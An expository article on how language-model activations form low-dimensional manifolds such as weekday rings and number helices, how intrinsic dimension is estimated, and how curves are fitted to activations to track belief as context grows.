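# Low-dimensional manifolds in language-model activations, and how movement along them tracks changing context

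## What it means for a model's activations to lie on a manifold and track belief

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes internally. When researchers plot the activations for related inputs, they often find an orderly shape. The days of the week sit around a loop in calendar order, and the years of the twentieth century follow a curve. Mathematicians call such curves and surfaces manifolds. Researchers study which shapes occur, how a model's position on them shifts as a text supplies new information, and whether the model relies on that position to produce its output.

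### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the end of a sentence can depend on the beginning.

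An activation, written h(ℓ, t), is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. Many experiments on this subject use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 100-token text therefore yields 3,200 activations, not counting the starting vectors.

If we treat an activation's 4,096 numbers as coordinates, the activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The distances and angles between such points matter much more than the individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles, which is a good reason to study the shapes that activations form rather than single numbers.

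### A circle in 4,096 dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekdays arranged in a ring in two models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, later fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday averages in Llama 3.1 8B. An idealised version of the ring has a short formula:

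h(θ) = c + r (u cos θ + v sin θ)

Here c is the centre, r is the radius, and u and v are two perpendicular vectors of length one, each with 4,096 entries. Monday sits at θ = 0°, Tuesday at 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, Wednesday at about 102.9°, and so on. Only θ varies from day to day, so locating a point on the ring takes only one number, which makes the ring's intrinsic dimension one. The ring lies in a two-dimensional plane within a 4,096-dimensional space. A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up, whatever the dimension of the space around it. A short stretch of the ring looks like a straight line, and a small patch of the globe looks like a flat map.

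Real rings are less tidy. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps between neighbouring days of 44° to 60°. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral ring in three dimensions and found that it also rises and falls along the third, which the usual top-down picture hides. They suggest that it bends because layers begin with linear operations. A linear operation can recover a value z from a gentle arc. If later layers also use z², z³ and so on, the curve has to bend through more dimensions to make those available too, though its intrinsic dimension stays at one.

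Modell and colleagues also define when a shape corresponds to a concept. They treat the concept as a set of values with distances between them, and assume a continuous one-to-one map from the values to activations. An interval of values then becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. This complicates the running example of the days of the week, because the seven averages are only points, and the circle through them is the researcher's addition until someone shows that activations also occur between the days and are meaningful there.

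### Movement along the text and movement through the layers

The activation h(ℓ, t) is indexed by layer ℓ and token position t, and "movement" can mean a change in either. Moving up through the layers at a fixed token shows successive stages of one calculation on the same text, while moving along the tokens at a fixed layer shows the same stage of calculation as the text gets longer. Only movement along the tokens can reflect new evidence, because no text is added between layers. "Trajectory" here means the sequence h(ℓ, 1), h(ℓ, 2), h(ℓ, 3), … at a fixed layer ℓ.

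Along a trajectory, the activation jumps between neighbouring tokens such as "on" and "Monday" because they are different words, which has little to do with belief. One remedy is to read the activation only at comparable points, such as the end of each sentence. Even then, a large movement may have nothing to do with the concept under study. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of 16-token web excerpts ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days, keeping the preceding words identical. In the plane of the ring, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, a large scatter given that neighbouring days lie about 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23, so the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

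### Belief states and one step of Bayes' rule

A belief state is a probability distribution over something unobserved, given the text so far. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) follows a model's ratings of emotion through short stories and defines a belief trajectory as the sequence of belief states as the text gets longer.

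Bayes' rule gives the correct update, which multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a story has not revealed what day it is, so each day starts at 1/7. The next sentence mentions that the post office is shut. Say the chance of that is 0.9 on a Sunday, 0.3 on a Saturday and 0.06 on each of the other five days. The products are 0.9/7, 0.3/7 and five times 0.06/7, which total 1.5/7. Dividing each day's product by the total gives 0.60 for Sunday, 0.20 for Saturday and 0.04 for each remaining day. These become the old probabilities when the story gives more evidence.

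Bigelow and colleagues view in-context learning, the change in a model's behaviour that its input causes while its weights stay fixed, as Bayesian belief updating: p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c, x) p(c | x) dc. The probability of output y given text x is an average of the probabilities that each hypothesis c predicts, weighted by the current belief in c. Experiments are needed to test whether a given model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

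A belief about the weekday consists of seven probabilities that sum to one, so the space of such beliefs has six dimensions, while the ring has only one. An angle on the ring can represent a day, but it cannot distinguish "certainly Tuesday" from "Monday or Wednesday, evenly", because Tuesday is the midpoint between the other two. If the model's activations represent that uncertainty, they must do so partly off the ring. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts that ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on another, through an even split, to the reverse. The activations stayed near the line from the centre through one day or the other instead of following the arc between them, and their radius was 21–27% smaller at the even split. At least in these prompts, distance from the centre varied with uncertainty much more than the angle did.

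This work often uses two tools, linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a linear function, w·h + b, trained to predict some quantity, such as the probability of Sunday, from an activation h. If it predicts well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain that quantity in a form that is easy to extract. Steering means changing an activation during a run, most simply by adding a vector to it, and letting the remaining layers continue from there. If the output then changes as predicted, this is evidence that the altered part of the activation helps cause the output.

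### Concepts as directions and concepts as curves

Both tools are popular in large part because of the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states it as the view that networks have features of the input "represented as directions in activation space". Each feature, such as the text being in French, has a fixed direction W, and an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen.

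Elhage and colleagues explain why networks would represent features as directions. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a layer that matches its input against a template naturally produces its output along a direction, which the next layer can pick out in a single step. They add that directions may help a network generalise beyond the neighbourhood of its training examples. They suspect that non-linear representations, though possible, are generally inefficient for networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between features is tolerable if few are active at a time.

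*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Weekday circles count against the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. Probe accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

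Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they add and scale linearly. A circle violates only the first, and it is not obvious that this matters much. The circle can lie in a plane that adds to other features in the ordinary way, and moving a point outward from the centre can still mean "more strongly Tuesday".

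The curve also represents how similar the values are. If the seven days had seven perpendicular directions of length one, every pair would be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. On an evenly spaced ring of radius one, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. Sunday is also next to Monday, which would be impossible if the days were placed in order along a straight line. The ring can't be split into two simpler features either. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes divides it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A ring's two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

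A single activation can combine straight and curved parts. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write the activation as the sum of these parts and separate them using the tangent space, the flat space that touches a shape at a point. Moving outward along a ray from the origin changes only the activation vector's length, so the vector lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centered on the origin, the vector is perpendicular to the tangent space. They trained a small network both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using circles, and to reproduce a short list of numbers. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations preserved performance on the list task but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but made performance on the list task much worse.

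Olah proposed testing whether the days of the week form a continuous ring or seven related directions by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had reported such shifts, with early times pulling a day towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times and found the shifts again, but the largest was 6.3°, while halfway to the next day would be about 26°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far. For weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, perhaps because there are only seven weekdays. Hue varies continuously and could behave differently, but Gupta and colleagues leave colour to later work.

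### Where the geometric view comes from

The idea that concepts have a geometry is older than language models. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent a domain such as colour as a space with a few dimensions, in which distance measures dissimilarity. Bigelow and colleagues summarise the theory as treating a concept as a convex region of that space, so anything lying between two examples of the concept is also an example. They extend the theory from points to probability distributions, which can represent a reader's uncertainty about where in the space a story belongs. Wurgaft and colleagues draw on the same tradition and mention that people who get the current day wrong most often name a neighbouring day, which is evidence for a weekday geometry in humans.

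The practice of analyzing many units together comes from neuroscience. Researchers who record a population of neurons can treat its joint activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, then look for simple shapes among the points. Elhage and colleagues describe population codes in neuroscience as closely related to superposition. Language models are easier to study in one respect because an experimenter can record every activation and change any of them.

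### Four claims to test

Saying that a model tracks belief on a manifold asserts four things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

1. The activations occupy few dimensions. Averages cannot establish this. Seven points fit into a flat space of six dimensions whatever the model does, so the evidence has to come from many individual activations.

2. Their arrangement matches the thing represented. Seven items can stand around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and direction, so calendar order is unlikely to be luck. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.99 between date and position along the curve. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a ring of months from word co-occurrence counts alone, with no language model involved. A good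 match may reflect only the statistics of the training text.

3. Position changes as evidence arrives. The movement has to agree with the update that the evidence warrants. In the post-office story, a reading of the belief in Sunday should climb from 1/7 to about 0.60 at the sentence about the post office, and a sentence with no bearing on the day should leave it where it was.

4. The model uses that position. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a successful probe speaks only to the forming. Interventions by Engels and colleagues indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their weekday circles for sums such as "two days after Monday". The same ring can be idle for another purpose. When Gupta and colleagues steered up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts that asked for an hour, the predicted hour moved by less than 0.02. A push of equal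 size in a direction off the ring moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

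## Estimating how many dimensions the activations occupy

The formula for the idealised weekday ring shows that it has one dimension. Real activations have no such formula, so researchers estimate the number of dimensions from the points themselves. Some methods measure how far the points spread in each direction, and others compare the distances between near neighbours. The two kinds of method can disagree even on perfect data, because a one-dimensional curve can bend through many directions.

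### Counting directions of spread

Principal component analysis (PCA) begins by subtracting the average from every activation. The first principal component is the direction in which the remaining points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the data's covariance matrix. One could count how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total variance, but 90% is an arbitrary choice. The participation ratio needs no cutoff:

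PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is k. Eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give 10² / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.9. The two weak directions together add only about 0.9 to the ratio.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r have variance r²/2 along each axis of the plane, so their participation ratio is 2. This is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the circle, and a ring that also rose and fell along a third axis would have a higher ratio. The participation ratio distinguishes the two arrangements of weekdays compared earlier, since it is 2 for seven averages evenly spaced on a ring and 6 for seven in perpendicular directions.

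### Counting from nearest neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN, which uses only each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points lie at random, with roughly constant density, on a d-dimensional surface. Exactly one other point lies closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it falls inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ is the ratio of the two volumes, (1/μ)^d. Therefore

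P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

The density has cancelled out, so it can differ from one region to another as long as it is nearly constant out to the second neighbour. The formula also implies that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate for N points:

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

The estimated dimension d is one divided by the average log ratio, so an average of 0.125 gives d = 8. The averaging has to come before the division because a point whose two neighbours are almost equally far away has a log ratio near zero, which can make its individual estimate enormous.

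This is the maximum-likelihood form of the estimator. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) sets it out. Facco and colleagues instead sorted the ratios, discarded the largest 10%, and fitted a straight line to the rest. With 2,500 points, they estimated 13.91 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, they estimated 22.16, but only 6.05 when they kept all the ratios. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that assume the surface is locally flat.

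On a densely sampled circle, a point's nearest neighbours lie along an almost straight piece of arc, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1, while the participation ratio gives 2. TwoNN fails on the seven weekday averages if they are evenly spaced, because each average then has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so every log ratio is zero and the formula divides by zero. Using thousands of individual activations would give a finite estimate, but if they form seven clumps, the nearest neighbours of a Tuesday activation are other Tuesday activations, and the estimate describes the scatter within a clump instead of the ring.

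### Sources of error

Small samples lower both estimates. A set of n points fits in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions, so its participation ratio can't exceed n − 1, and it can be lower still. Random points with equal variance in all 4,096 directions should have a participation ratio of 4,096, but a sample of 1,000 gives only about 800. The number of points TwoNN needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Denti and colleagues show that the expected ratio r₂/r₁ is d/(d − 1), which is 1.14 in 8 dimensions and 1.01 in 100, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested the estimators on manifolds of known dimension and found that they underestimate drastically more as the dimension rises. Researchers therefore usually treat high estimates as lower bounds.

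Noise raises both the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate. Adding noise with variance 0.001 in every direction to a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions raises the participation ratio from 2 to about 51. Along each axis of the circle's plane, the noise has only 1/500 of the circle's variance, but across all dimensions its variance totals 4.1, compared with 1 for the circle. Denti and colleagues tested TwoNN on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with added noise. The estimate was 2.99, although the spiral itself is one-dimensional.

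More data can make the noise problem worse for TwoNN, because neighbours get closer together until the distances between them are mostly noise. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with around 1,000 points and climbed as they added more. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. Denti and colleagues' alternative, Gride, keeps all the points but compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. If those neighbours are too far away, the curvature of the surface affects the estimate, so using Gride also involves looking for a plateau.

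A few coordinates with very large variance can dominate an estimate of dimension. Adding a fifth eigenvalue of 100 to the earlier four lowers the participation ratio from 2.9 to 1.2. TwoNN is also affected because the large coordinate largely determines which points are neighbours, which pulls the estimate towards 1 unless the sample is very dense. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance prevents this but also magnifies coordinates that contain only noise, so it is safer to report results both with and without rescaling.

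### The rise and fall across layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello, 2023) measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of transformers trained on proteins and images. The dimension rose in the first layers and then fell sharply. The layers at the low point gave the most useful representations for other tasks.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for the same pattern in five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. They used 20-token passages in batches of 10,000 and kept the activation at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole passage. They estimated the dimension with Gride, usually at a scale of about 32 neighbours, and got values on the order of ten. The estimate peaked between layers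 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. When they shuffled the words of the source texts, the estimate stayed low across the layers. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the peak grew during training.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model first forms an abstract representation of the passage at the peak. Probes for grammar and meaning, and classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, began to perform fairly well there. This conflicts with the 2023 suggestion that meaning is clearest in the valley after the peak. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in the participation ratio. When different sequences ended in the same token, so that only the context varied, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off.

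Schulte and Rügamer found the early rise again in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, but they argue that it can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Their proof uses Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such maps can't raise a set's dimension, for example by turning a curve into a sheet. Neural networks consist almost entirely of Lipschitz steps, so the true dimension can only stay level or fall from layer to layer. They add that a language model's finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of texts, and therefore a countable set of activations, which has dimension zero.

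Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rising estimates to the way distances change in the early layers, where near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts and the ratios of their distances move towards 1. If r₁ and r₂ grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 2.0 and 2.2, the log ratio falls from 0.182 to 0.095, and the dimension it implies rises from 5.5 to 10.5. They also found that the estimates rise and fall together with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They suggest that the layer-by-layer curves really reflect this spread.

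The proof is about dimension at infinitely small distances, but every measurement uses points a finite distance apart. A ribbon a thousand times longer than it is wide looks like a curve if the sampled points are further apart than its width. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold makes the ribbon look like a sheet, although it already had two dimensions. Facco and colleagues had already argued that the dimension at infinitely small distances is often useless. A molecule of N atoms can in principle move in 3N directions, but it barely moves in most of them, and a chemist wants to count the directions in which it moves appreciably.

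The proof also does not directly cover the language-model measurements, because a layer acts on the activations at every position, while the measurements include only those at the last position. Attention adds information from earlier words to that position, so the dimension measured there could rise without contradicting the theorem. Still, the theorem and the distance measurements are good reasons not to interpret a peak of, say, 30 as thirty underlying variables. It is safer to conclude that passages differ from one another in more directions in the layers near the peak than in earlier or later ones.

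### Forty components for a path of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modelled written reasoning as the path of a drifting particle. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence as eight models worked through standard question sets, which gave about 9,800 paths and 40,000 steps. The first 40 principal components explained only about half the variance. They call this 40-dimensional space a manifold, but they say they chose it because modelling 2,048 or more dimensions is impractical, and they don't claim that the paths stay inside it. We can also infer little about intrinsic dimension from this result, because even a one-dimensional curve could need more than 40 components if it winds enough.

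Carson and Reisizadeh model each step as a drift that depends on the current position, plus random noise. A single linear rule for the drift explained about 51% of the variance in the next activation. The errors fell into clusters, so they allowed the path to switch among four hidden regimes, each with its own drift and noise. This raised the explained variance to about 68% on held-out paths. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74%, and a version without the 40-component projection explained 60%. They suspect that the larger space led to overfitting. Dropping half the variance can evidently help prediction, but the language model may still use the dropped half.

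They also inserted misinformation into about 3,000 longer reasoning paths from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. Here the first 40 components accounted for about 87% of the variance, so 40 components can summarize a narrow collection of texts well even when they summarize a broader one poorly. At each sentence they asked the language model whether the false claim was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". The scores clustered near 0 and 1. A three-regime model correctly predicted which side a path would end on in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma. It is unclear how much better this is than simpler methods, because the article's text and table give different figures for them.

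### Token embeddings that fail the test

A more basic objection is that the points may not lie on a manifold at all. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on token embeddings, the models' starting vectors. For each token, they counted how many others lie within distance r and plotted the count against r on log-log axes. On a manifold that doesn't bend too sharply, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, so a significant change of slope at small distances is evidence against a manifold.

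They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, in which the dimension can drop as r grows. A rough comparison is a strand of spaghetti, which looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. If the dimension rises as r grows, the data don't fit even a fibre bundle.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
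|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere. The strongest rejections are far beyond chance, with p-values from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ down to 5 × 10⁻⁹. For the other tokens, the failure to reject is not evidence for a manifold. Many of the failing tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some of those that violated the fibre-bundle structure have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "monitor". Every model except Pythia, three of the four, had at least one token of that kind.

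Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp bends could also fail the test, because they had to estimate by eye the range of distances over which the straight-line rule should hold. Such a manifold would be of little practical use, since tiny movements along it could change its direction completely.

Robinson and colleagues give two mathematical arguments that neither context nor later layers smooth out the irregularities in the embeddings. First, if the set of embeddings isn't a manifold, then the set of all sequences of w embeddings can't be a manifold for both of two consecutive values of w. Second, under certain conditions on the lengths of the prompt and the response, almost all possible transformers preserve the irregularities in their outputs. But a trained transformer is not a random choice from the possible ones, and both arguments concern the set of all sequences,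 which can be irregular as a whole and still contain regular parts. For example, two sheets of paper that cross along a line don't form a manifold, but a circle drawn on one of them, away from the crossing, does.

The work on weekdays and years needs only a weaker claim, that for one family of inputs, at one layer, activations lie near a curve or surface of low dimension. Anyone making this claim has to specify how near. In Gupta and colleagues' weekday data, the scatter within a day, once corrected for the preceding text, was about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring days. The circular arrangement is clear at the scale of that gap, but below about a quarter of it there is only scatter. Neither the failed tests nor the argument that a countable set has dimension zero rules out this weaker claim. But the claim doesn't justify quoting one dimension for all of a model's activations, or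 measuring distances along a supposed surface between any two tokens. Robinson and colleagues warn that such distances may be unstable and unrelated to meaning.

### Many texts at one position, or one text at many

Two recent papers report opposite trends in dimension, but they measure different things. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that dimension rises with token position. It compared activations from many texts at the same position, so its estimate reflects how texts differ from one another. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the path moves within a single sequence, using seven consecutive activations, and found that dimension falls as context grows.

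A toy example shows how both can happen. Suppose the activation for each text is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of length a that is perpendicular to the shared vector and to every other text's own vector. As the texts go on and their subjects diverge, a grows. Lubana and colleagues' measure scales every activation to length 1, averages the squared cosine between pairs from different texts, and takes the inverse. The cosine is 1/(1 + a²), so the measure equals (1 + a²)². It is 1 when a = 0, 4 when a = 1 and 25 when a = 2. Each text's activations move along a straight line, so the participation ratio of its own path is 1. If the path had varied in several directions before following the line, its dimension would have fallen while the dimension across texts rose.

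The example also shows that the rise is ambiguous. Lubana and colleagues take it to mean that later activations contain more concepts. Their measure is a participation ratio computed without the usual first step of subtracting the average, so a large shared part keeps it low. In the example, subtracting the average would give the same dimension for every a above zero. The shared part can have a strong effect in real models. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine of about 0.8 between Pythia's activations for different prompts, which alone would cap the measure at about 1.6 (1/0.8²). As a control, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, which made the measure nearly constant. This shows that the rise depends on position, but it doesn't show whether texts gain new directions or the shared part shrinks.

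Hosseini and colleagues compute the participation ratio from seven points, so it can't exceed 6. The fall they report describes the shape of a short stretch of path in Gemma 2 27B, not the number of dimensions available to the model. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) also builds each cloud from a single text, but it includes every token of a generated answer, up to 15,000. The researchers first subtract each answer's average, which removes any constant difference between answers. Lubana and colleagues' cloud keeps those differences.

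Even for a single text, whether the estimated dimension rises or falls with more context can depend on how much context the model already has. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) limited how many preceding tokens Pythia 1B could use while reading one article. The paper estimated dimension from how quickly the number of pairs of points within a distance r grows with r. The estimate rose from about 3 to about 8 as the limit increased to 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts.

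## Fitting curves and surfaces to activations

An estimate of a manifold's dimension tells us how many coordinates it has, but not how to compute them from an activation. To read a value such as a day or a month off an activation, researchers fit a curve or surface to activations from inputs whose values they know. The fitting is simple, but it involves several choices that affect the resulting shape.

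### From prompts to a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues built their weekday curve for Llama 3.1 8B from questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They first used PCA to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64, then averaged the activations for each answer to get seven centroids. The Wednesday centroid, for example, is the average over every question whose answer is Wednesday, including "What day is three days after Sunday?" Averaging keeps what those questions share and largely cancels the effects of the starting day and the number of days. They then fitted a cubic spline through the centroids. This is a chain of cubic polynomials, one for each gap between neighbouring centroids, with matching slope and curvature where two pieces meet. For a cyclic quantity such as the day of the week, the last piece runs back to the first centroid.

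They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the seven days and to everything else, took the square root of each average, and fitted another spline to the results. Because of the square roots, the straight-line distance between two points, divided by √2, equals the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Certainty about Monday and certainty about Tuesday are 1 apart, and an even split between the two days is 0.54 from each.

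The final step compares geodesic distance, the length of the path along the curve, with straight-line distance. On the ideal weekday ring, Tuesday is 0.87 radii from Monday in a straight line and 0.90 along the ring, while Thursday is 1.95 radii from Monday in a straight line and 2.69 along the ring. Straight-line distance therefore understates large separations, and it can make distant values look like neighbours when a curve winds back near itself. In Wurgaft and colleagues' data, distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36, respectively.

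The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because both splines are fitted through the centroids in the known order of the values. Each geodesic distance is therefore a sum of gaps taken in the same sequence on both curves, and such sums tend to correlate whatever the curves look like. The low straight-line figures are more informative, because they show that the activation curves bend a great deal.

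If the inputs vary in two ways, the same approach gives a surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that layer 19 activations for colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie near a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. Hue varies around the bowl, and lightness is the other dimension.

### Choices that change the shape

The choice of layer and token affects what the curve represents. Wurgaft and colleagues used layer 28 of 32 and prompts that call for a weekday as the next word. In such prompts, Gupta and colleagues measured a total probability of 0.74 for the seven weekday names at the answer position, compared with 0.02 at the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." A ring fitted at a late layer on prompts that call for a weekday may therefore largely reflect the word the model is about to output. Gupta and colleagues also fitted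 a ring at layer 2, where moving an activation around the ring changed the output in steps. The same movement at layer 28 changed it more smoothly.

The number of components matters because PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of what that variance represents. In Gupta and colleagues' clock-time test, which used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the first component was almost entirely clock time and the weekday ring lay in the second and third, so a plot of the first two would not have shown the ring. Applying PCA to the centroids instead of the individual activations avoids this problem, but it also removes the scatter within each day, which makes the ring look cleaner than it is.

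A centroid can also fall where no activation lies. If half of the prompts in a group produce activations near Monday and half near Tuesday, the centroid falls between the two clusters. Gupta and colleagues therefore examined such clusters separately when testing prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day.

The spline adds a further assumption, since only the smoothness condition determines its path between centroids. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) compared splines with paths that a trained network kept close to the observed activations. Between July and September, the spline curved widely through August's centroid, crossed regions with few activations, and produced diffuse output probabilities. In a task with 22 centroids in sequence, the spline was farther from the data than it had been for weekdays or months.

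### Calendar circles and the number helix

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months without choosing in advance which quantities to look for. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned directions, grouped the directions that pointed in similar ways, and looked at the shape each group produced. Their result prompted much of the later work on curved features.

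Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that language models represent whole numbers on a helix. One coordinate grows with the number, while other pairs of coordinates trace circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 27 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. The number 2, the last digit of 27 + 15 = 42, is also at 72°.

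Llama 3.1 8B seems to use these number circles for months too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the model answers "What month is four months after June?" by adding 6 and 4, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 at layer 18. So even when the twelve months form a visible circle, the model may not use that circle for the calculation.

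Todd and colleagues tested how much these shapes matter by training the model's activations towards them. The original model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it scored 36.3% over all sums up to 96. They trained a small set of added weights to move the layer-18 centroids for the starting month and the number of months to their ideal places on the circles, without scoring the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circle coordinates into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the ideal circles therefore improved the model mostly through changes outside the circles.

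### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a fitted curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a line of text will end. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to make this prediction.

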